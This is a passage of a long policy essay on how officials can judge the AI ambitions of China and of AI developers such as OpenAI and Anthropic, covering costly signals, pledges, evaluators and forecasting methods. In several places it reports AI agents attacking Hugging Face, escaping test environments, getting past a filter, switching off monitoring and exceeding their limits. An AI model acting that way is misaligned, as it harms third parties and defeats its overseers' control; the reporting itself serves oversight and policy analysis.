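Specialists who read Chinese plans and follow Chinese companies disagree about what the government wants. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Physical integration means putting AI into robots and other machines. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that the Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, disagrees and argues that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy.

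Sheehan's side relies heavily on AI Plus, the policy the State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. The policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It sets targets for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. But the omission is weaker evidence than people sometimes suggest, because a plan for putting AI into hospitals and factories would probably leave out AGI even if another part of the government were funding AGI development.

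The five-year plan of March 2026 is a better test because it covers research as well as use. It does mention AGI, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but "explore" is cautious compared with other verbs in the plan. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article in Red Flag Manuscripts, a magazine from the publishers of the Party's theory journal, quotes a passage that promises to "accelerate" innovation in digital technology and to "deepen and expand" AI Plus. Officials who read such plans for instructions would see that the centre was in more of a hurry about these goals than about AGI.

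Other official texts give some support to the Jamestown view. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, a body of about two dozen top Party leaders, told officials to attach importance to developing general AI and to guarding against its risks. The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so officials may have been thinking of chatbots that can handle many tasks. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research academy, repeats Xi Jinping's view that AI is a strategic question for China. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, a survey by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), places China in the "first tier" of AI countries and at a critical window. These writers were clearly serious about competing in AI, but none of these statements commits China to building AGI first.

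American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised, including its stock market listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. That comparison overstates the gap, because Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, but this is still far less than the hundreds of billions that American companies are putting into data centres. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, once told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company was selling AI services to the Pentagon, and private American spending since then has made his claim a poor guide to how much the two countries spend in total.

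Chinese companies that want more chips often can't buy them, so low spending doesn't show a lack of interest. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. The article in *Red Flag Manuscripts* acknowledges that other countries still control the supply of the best chips for training models. Its author hopes the shortage will free China from what he calls the West's "brute-force aesthetics" of amassing chips and electricity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital, it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale.

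So China may have chosen adoption partly because it had too few chips to race to AGI. In that case, its behaviour could change if it obtained many more, from Nvidia or its own factories. Chan's reading would then gain support if companies used most of the chips to serve customers, and lose support if they put most of them into ever larger training runs. The government's failure so far to gather computing power in one place would also be stronger evidence against a state-run sprint if China had chips to spare.

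Chinese companies talk about AGI much more openly than the government does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal and that its problem was getting advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea of self-improving AI "very plain".

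Executives have reasons to tell investors and recruits that they are pursuing AGI. They also don't all mean the same thing by the term. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that enlarging language models will produce AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A laboratory that teaches robots to handle objects can sincerely claim to pursue AGI without competing in the race that Aschenbrenner described. But DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba build large language models, and it would be odd to dismiss their stated goal while taking OpenAI's identical one seriously.

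On this evidence, Sheehan and Chan describe the government's priorities better than Jamestown does. AGI has entered official vocabulary, but the five-year plan doesn't support calling it "central". The American claim is most accurate about several Chinese companies, which do want AGI but have much less computing power than their American competitors. If one of them came close, Beijing could decide within weeks to give it every chip it needed, and no plan published in March 2026 would show this in advance.

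Zilan Qian, who writes about Chinese technology policy, argues that foreigners mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. The AI Plus targets are easy to misread this way. A headline that China "will" have AI agents nearly everywhere by 2030 describes a State Council target, and the local officials who must report progress towards it have an incentive to overstate it. People often infer capability from China's AI plans, which is the reverse of the Taiwan case, where they inferred a plan to invade from an order about capability.

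### The *Qiushi* article

Both sides of this argument can cite an article published in mid-November 2026 in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. According to jacquesthibs, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI development.

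How much outsiders can learn about the leadership from a *Qiushi* article depends on who wrote it. The 1 June issue, summarised in a translation of Qiushi (2026), opened with a speech Xi gave to the Politburo in January. Such an article is close to an instruction. The journal also prints essays by officials, such as Yu Xiaohui's, and surveys by its own staff, and its website carries lesser commentary. An American reader may see any of these introduced with "the Party's top journal says". Some readers take the November article as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. That is a reasonable starting assumption for anything in *Qiushi* that does not come from Xi or repeat a leadership decision.

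The translation is also in dispute. The article's term, *zhineng baofa*, can mean "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Chinese has a more literal phrase, *zhineng baozha*. Yu (余, 2026), a columnist on the Sina website, used that phrase three months earlier in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* for the scenario in which AI systems do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year. The *Qiushi* writer may therefore have meant something vaguer than the American theory. The ambiguity matters less for the article's warning, which is about AI with its own goals that endangers human survival, however quickly it arrives.

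Similar warnings had appeared earlier in the year. In February the state newspaper China Daily published an interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), in which Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first. The editors noted that the views were not necessarily the paper's. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong's commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026). It cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that humans lose control of AI completely. It also included the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun, but concluded that more and more people saw the risk as real. In November the warning appeared in the journal itself, which carries more authority than the website.

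Other Chinese officials and advisers have raised different concerns about AI. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, sees AI as an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. A government with that fear might tighten its control over what chatbots say and who owns the data without restricting research on more capable models. Ten days after the *Qiushi* article, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to the intelligence services, called for faster legislation on AI on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he warned of faked videos, the manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms. He also wanted the state to use AI to spot threats earlier. An AI law along those lines would not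 confirm that China's leaders had accepted the warning about human survival.

Some advisers flatly oppose slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development is the main thing and that China should not restrict AI just because people are worried. He made an exception for systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Sia.ru's Russian report *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* took his remarks from the news agency TASS, which had taken them from the *South China Morning Post*.

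His exception is close to what the cautious voices want. *如何给智能体划边界？* (Guangming Online, 2026) describes four rules that Fang Binxing, a prominent cybersecurity engineer, proposed at a conference on large models on 20 November. An AI system may plan, but not rewrite its final goal. It may improve itself, but not approve its own evolution, and it may use resources and tools, but not expand its own supply of them or its own permissions. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, Fan (范, 2026), a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, also accepts that society needs AGI and insists that people must be able to trace and correct what it does. Fan doubts that guardrails added to a finished model will be enough, since a capable model may find ways round them. If the *Qiushi* article does lead to a policy, rules like these on what AI agents may do seem more likely than a pause.

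Another explanation is possible because the article came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, where the two discussed AI. The editors may have wanted to prepare Party members for an agreement, or to give American officials the impression that China shared their concerns. Either would be easier than changing what Chinese companies are allowed to build.

A rough calculation shows how much the article should change an analyst's estimate. She might begin with a 10 per cent chance that Party leaders have decided to restrain the most advanced AI. If she would expect such an article 60 per cent of the time after a decision like that, and 20 per cent of the time without one, her estimate should rise to 25 per cent. She then waits a year to see whether Xi or the Politburo repeats the warning about human survival. She might put the chance of that at 80 per cent if the leaders have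 decided on restraint and 10 per cent if they haven't. If they repeat the warning, her estimate should rise to about 73 per cent. If they don't, it should fall to about 7 per cent, below her original 10. These numbers are guesses, but she has recorded in advance which result should lower her estimate.

Officials would have to act on a statement by Xi, but a measure that required China to give something up would be better confirmation. One example is a binding rule that a company must get approval before it lets a model train its successor. Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model would be an early test of such a rule. If regulators made Zhipu wait while American companies went ahead, the delay would be hard to explain as propaganda.

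Even confirming that China's leaders had changed their beliefs would not show whether they intend to race. If they came to expect an intelligence explosion, they could restrain their companies or try to get there before the Americans. An official who already accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast can read the article as the awakening Aschenbrenner predicted, while one who hopes for a treaty can read it as a sign that China might agree to one. To tell which reading is right, analysts would have to find out what Beijing did next with its chips and companies.

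### How Chinese observers read American statements

Chinese writers have the same problem reading Washington's intentions, and they disagree too. The Sina columnist accepts *Situational Awareness* as a sound guide to where AI is going. He repeats its forecast that AGI will probably arrive by the end of the decade and its description of states competing to build computing power, and he cites American laboratories' claims as signs that AI has begun to improve itself. Aschenbrenner wrote the essay mainly to persuade Americans to build faster, but it can now convince a Chinese reader that the United States is already doing so, whether or not Washington has an AGI project.

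The scholar Jiang Yuhao is much more sceptical of American ambitions. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and gave regulators 60 days to define it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Jiang responded in a Chinese policy journal that a new name would not fix the technology's economic problems. He argues that American companies have spent enormous sums on AI without making businesses outside the technology sector much more productive. A reader persuaded by Jiang would see little reason to rush to catch up with the Americans.

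Official and state media tend to present American statements as signs of carelessness or hostility. Zhong's commentary blames the Hugging Face attack partly on an American approach that leaves AI to the market and gives too little attention to safety. Fu accuses unnamed countries of using their technological lead to contain rivals by cutting supply chains, a complaint that fits the American chip restrictions. Anyone can check these claims about American behaviour, but both writers also use them to support policies they want at home, much as American companies use claims about China.

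Chinese newspapers also pass on American warnings about AI. A translator's blog (Cowhig, 2026) presents an article from *Global Times*, a state tabloid, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *Global Times* took the story from the American outlet Axios. Chinese readers can therefore learn what worried American researchers think almost as soon as Americans do. Some may conclude that the danger is real, and others may wonder why Anthropic keeps building AI.

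On 23 November, *The New York Times* published an opinion article arguing that Beijing would soon panic over AI and clamp down on its own companies. The tabloid *Global Times* called this fiction in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, said that Americans were projecting their own anxiety, and pointed to AI Plus as the actual policy. The rebuttal fits the view that *Qiushi* had not announced a change of course, but it is weak evidence because the tabloid would probably have attacked the American article even if a change were coming.

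## How far can an AI developer's stated aims be trusted?

OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors say more about their plans than most governments do. They have announced that they intend to build AGI, warned that it could be extremely dangerous, and said they will take precautions. Toner (2024), who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, told senators that public perceptions differ most from insiders' views at the handful of companies trying to build AGI. Many outsiders take the talk of AGI for marketing, but many people at the companies mean it literally. Officials also have to judge whether the companies intend to take the precautions they describe, and whether they will still take them when doing so becomes expensive.

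### How a company differs from a rival state

The US government can regulate an American company or take it to court, neither of which it can do to the Politburo. In June 2026 it imposed what Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* calls a blanket restriction on access to Anthropic's most advanced models by foreign governments, including close allies. It also put pressure on OpenAI over its GPT-5.6 models, which the company first released only to a small group of partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy as changeable but notes that the government is now regulating powerful AI in a way it had said it wouldn't.

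On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the attack one of 80 known incidents. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal emails and test records, the kind of evidence no foreign ministry could get from Beijing.

Employees can also resign and talk to reporters, as several Anthropic researchers did in September.

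In one respect, though, a company is harder to read than a state, because its aims can change quickly. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019, and both it and Anthropic may soon sell shares to the public. A chief executive can make a promise sincerely and find a year later that investors or a competitor's new model have made it very hard to keep. Officials therefore need to ask what would make the company change its aims, even when they are sure nobody is lying. A share sale would increase the pressure for revenue, but it would also make some statements more informative, because American law makes companies liable for misleading investors.

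### Four types of costly signal

The main attempt to apply the theory of costly signals to AI developers is *Decoding Intentions*, a brief that Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET in October 2023. It distinguishes four types of signal by when the sender incurs the cost. Political scientists had long written about two of them, tying hands and sunk costs, and Kai Quek added the other two in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The developer examples below come from the brief's table, which akito-fujita (2023) reprints with a Japanese translation in a piece also titled *Decoding Intentions*.

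| Type | When the sender pays | Example for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on backing down from a public commitment | Releasing key information about a model's training data, performance and dangerous capabilities |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Investing in trusted hosting services and testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Committing to monitor incidents in real time and to follow common standards for recording them |
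| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can win some of it back | Publishing impact assessments and the results of internal audits |

Some of these examples fit loosely. Releasing information about one model does not commit a company to anything, so a public promise to test every model, which the brief also mentions, is a clearer case of tying hands.

The examples also differ in how well they distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Any company that sells AI to banks and hospitals has a commercial reason to build testing facilities, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. Publishing internal audits is more informative, provided the company can't choose which ones to publish, because a company with bad results has more to lose. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may count costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

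### ChatGPT and Claude

The brief compared two signals from 2022 and 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a long document describing the model's dangers and what the company had done about them. Preparing it took time, and publishing it exposed OpenAI to embarrassment. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the card still failed to signal a commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had already set competitors rushing to release similar products.

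Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, but held it back until another company had released something similarly capable. According to the brief, the revenue Anthropic gave up was an installment cost, and the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

Anthropic probably did lose something by delaying, but the evidence is weaker than the brief suggests. Outsiders learned Anthropic's reasons from the company itself, which said in March 2023 that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first. A small company with an untested product might have waited anyway, and OpenAI also spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A delay is also evidence of a company's priorities only while it lasts. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version beat GPT-4 on most common tests. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier delay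 that Anthropic would always let others go first was wrong.

### The quarrel on OpenAI's board

Toner was still an OpenAI director when the brief appeared. Altman reprimanded her and told colleagues in an email that the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, according to Futurism, which took the email from *The New York Times*. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* also cites the *Times* for its report that he tried to have her removed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* repeats a claim in *The New Yorker*, from one person familiar with the events, that he set directors against one another to get her removed. Many outlets carried the story, but they mostly repeated the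 reports in the *Times* and *The New Yorker*.

On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired Altman. Staff and investors revolted, he was back within five days, and Toner left the board.

People who knew about the brief could easily conclude that a faction worried about safety had tried to stop OpenAI's work. Toner denied this at the time, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). The following May she said the board's reason for firing Altman was that, after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises one example from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

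OpenAI can point to a law firm's review of the affair, carried out for the new board. The review found that trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down, but that concern about product safety or the pace of development was not the reason they fired him. The new board kept him and said it had full confidence in him.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, the affair shows the risk of relying on executives instead of checking the records. The directors had a legal right to see the company's records but relied on the chief executive to tell them what a safety committee had decided. An official or outside evaluator who depends on briefings from executives is in a worse position than the directors were.

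### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up. This was a clear case of tying hands, since the pledge demanded little of the company until a pause was required.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. According to The Next Web, the new version commits the company only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

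Kaplan's argument is a serious one. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors carried on, the most capable models would soon belong to companies that might be less careful, and Anthropic would have less influence over the industry and lawmakers. The change was also less abrupt than it looked. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic had already said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

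Competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when competition gives a company reason not to pause. Under the new rule, a company pauses only if it is well ahead. If every leading developer adopted that rule, none would pause in a close race. Changed circumstances can justify changing a pledge, but the case is much stronger when the pledge was not meant to hold in those circumstances.

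Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, saying that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If she is right, the company's original pledge was never a reliable sign of its intentions. Two other events that spring make her view hard to accept entirely. Days after the policy changed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had never before given that label to an American company. In April, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had similar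 tools.

Both decisions also brought Anthropic favourable attention, which makes them weaker evidence. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Within one week, Anthropic withdrew one commitment because it had become too expensive and kept another at great expense. Officials would do better to judge each commitment separately than to decide whether Anthropic as a whole is trustworthy.

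Anthropic did at least announce the change, so officials who had treated the old pledge as a substitute for legislation knew they could no longer rely on it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it suspended for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

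At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

Shelving the release was costly, and anyone could see that the model had not come out, but what this shows about OpenAI's aims is less clear. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, and OpenAI was already facing investigations, so a company concerned only with sales and lawsuits might have made the same choice. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a product with a serious defect that customers would notice, but weaker evidence of what it would do about a danger that only its own researchers could see.

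Outsiders could not observe the training pauses at all. They could only compare OpenAI's statements with one another and with what its employees said.

OpenAI has also published findings that hurt its own interests. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta used this disclosure in his lawsuit. His use of it made the disclosure a costly signal after the fact, but may also lead other developers to disclose less.

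### The promise to admit outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access and publish their main findings "without editorial control." Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

There are good reasons to want evaluators working inside a developer. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is correct. The promise also carried risks, since evaluators might find something embarrassing or take secrets to a competitor.

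The companies began to worry about that drawback almost immediately. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

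Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard, because in December 2025 it had announced a partnership to help its clients adopt Claude.

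A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The terms vary:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will set its own priorities within an agreed scope.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception and manipulation.
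- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Altman had agreed to match employee-level access, but the agreements give access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less, and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI could fairly answer that this is a first phase and that nobody forced it to go this far.

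OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo negotiated the right to explain how removals affect its conclusions. An official who reads the reports can therefore learn roughly how much the assessors could not see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored what they found.

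### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

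The accord has no legal force, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine. A careless company could have signed almost as easily as a careful one.

It has since become somewhat more specific. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that they would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also reports that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has appointed an auditor, but it will be much harder to find out whether the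 auditor is any good.

Voluntary promises may also carry legal risk. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive and broke California's law on unfair competition. OpenAI answers that he has singled it out over a problem every major developer has found. If he wins, safety promises will expose companies to lawsuits, which would give careless companies a reason to keep quiet and careful ones a reason to make their promises vague.

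| Statement or act | Cost to the company | What outsiders could check | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Little until a pause fell due | The policy's text | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Lost time | Almost nothing | The August hold ended within the month; the September pause had no fixed end |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A delayed product | That the model had not come out | OpenAI dropped the October release |
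| Anthropic's promise on evaluators | Exposure of secrets and faults | METR's reports, once published | Begun in October, with approval rights over new evaluators' reports |
| OpenAI's promise on evaluators | The same | Reports, with redactions explained | Begun in November, with narrower access than promised |
| White House accord | Very little at signing | Whether auditors and committees exist | First deadlines set for December and January |

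### Tobacco, social media and drugs

Officials often judge AI developers by comparing them with earlier industries. At the Senate hearing where Altman testified in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to respond adequately to social media and must not repeat the mistake with AI. Amodei himself made a darker comparison on American television in November 2025, when he said that developers who kept quiet about dangers could end up like the cigarette companies.

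American tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements in 1954 to treat people's health as their first responsibility. For decades afterward, they paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, although their own scientists accepted it. Leaks and lawsuits exposed millions of pages of internal documents, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had defrauded the public.

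AI developers generally acknowledge that their technology is dangerous, and some critics accuse them of exaggerating, so they don't fit an official's expectation, drawn from the tobacco industry, that companies will deny the dangers they know about. The comparison fits particular incidents better. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment while assuring the public that it kept testing under strict control. The tobacco case suggests checking the company's internal records to find out what it knew, but it isn't evidence of what those records contain. The two industries also have different motives, because cigarette companies could not remove the harm without losing the product, whereas an AI company can often sell more by making its models reliable.

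Social media companies earn money by holding people's attention, and in 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, showed that the company had studied the harm Instagram did to some teenage girls. The comparison with social media closely fits the complaints of at least eight other states, which accuse OpenAI of endangering children and giving adults dangerous medical advice through ChatGPT. It fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because that attack happened during internal testing and involved no users. A legislator who thinks only of social media may therefore write good rules for chatbots without writing any for training runs.

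Other critics, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, say that letting AI companies police themselves is like letting drug companies sell medicines without approval. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the companies are sincere. Even honest drug companies have to submit their trial results, because they can be wrong about their own products. That makes the comparison a safer guide to regulation than the tobacco analogy, but officials can't use it to judge what a developer intends.

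### One insider's word

The other shortcut is to trust a person who seems well informed. Altman's unsupported warning in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project shows the risk of relying on an executive, but critics of the companies can be just as unreliable. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) presented one technology insider's view that Anthropic's alarm about its own models was a hype machine for cornering the market. The insider may be right that the warnings helped Anthropic sell its products. But allied governments were by then already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, so the claims about its abilities had some basis.

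Toner is a much better source, but only on some questions. She could speak from experience about what Altman told the board up to November 2023, but when she testified to the Senate in September 2024, she had to rely on her contacts for anything newer. She was also involved in the dispute she described.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Both accounts could be accurate, since a message to an evaluator might have helped safety and also broken company rules. Because the two men have a grievance and OpenAI has an interest in its own version, officials would need to see the messages to know what happened.

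Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That claim matters more than the reason for the dismissals in judging OpenAI's promises, and Apollo's six evaluators will be well placed to test it. But their agreement bars them from publishing what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

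## Which methods make such judgments more accurate?

Officials will keep comparing current rivals with past ones and relying on informants, because they often have little else to go on. Researchers have tested several ways of doing both more carefully. Some have worked well in experiments, but others, including one that American intelligence agencies have taught for decades, have made little difference.

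### Many analogies instead of one

Henry Cabot Lodge needed only one past case, Munich, to argue for war in Vietnam. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure that makes experts look for more:

1. An administrator describes the target case and lists the decisions the parties might make.
2. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as they can think of, noting how each resembles the target and how it differs.
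3. The expert rates how similar each case is to the target, for example from 0 to 10.
4. The expert matches the outcome of each past case with a decision on the list.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

The administrator does the last step, so an expert can't list five cases and then return to the conclusion they already wanted. They can still inflate a rating. But with this method, Dean Rusk would have had to give a numerical rating to Dien Bien Phu in 1965, and George Ball to Korea, and Johnson could have asked them to explain the difference.

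The test used eight real conflicts, either obscure or disguised so that few people would recognise them. Experts who relied on their own judgment picked the decision the parties had made 32 per cent of the time. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, and those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time.

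Unaided experts did only slightly better than guessing, which would have been right 28 per cent of the time. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) report 106 forecasts by experts, whose accuracy ranged from 73 per cent on a nurses' pay dispute to zero on a hostile takeover. University students were right 29 per cent of the time. Experts with less than five years' experience of managing conflicts did slightly better than those with more, at 36 per cent against 29. In a later version of the paper, they added that the experts who were most confident in their forecasts were right less often than the others. These groups were small, but the results give officials no reason to prefer more experienced or more confident advisers.

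Green and Armstrong also asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would end in each way. They were right 33 per cent of the time, the same as those who just chose the most likely decision. Imagining a *reference class*, a set of comparable cases whose outcomes give a starting probability, apparently does not replace finding real cases.

The evidence covers only eight conflicts, and only one was between states. The others involved people such as artists, football players and company directors. In the one about nations preparing for war, experts using no special method were right half the time, but they made only eight forecasts. Participants also chose from lists of three to six answers, written by researchers who knew what had happened. A government has to write its own list and may leave out what its rival is about to do. Experts who can name two close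 precedents may also know more about the subject anyway, which weakens the 60 per cent figure.

Green and Armstrong helped develop the method they were testing, so results from other researchers matter. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* found that structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4 per cent over unaided judgment, and by more when people had more expertise and used more analogies, or more relevant ones. Group methods brought larger gains, of 27 per cent with the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and revise their own, and 54.4 per cent when experts discussed the question together. Litsiou (2021), in *Forecasting the success of megaprojects with Judgmental methods*, found the same order in an experiment about a large leisure facility, with discussion the most accurate, followed by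 Delphi, structured analogies and unaided judgment. Green and Armstrong, however, had found that collaboration did not help.

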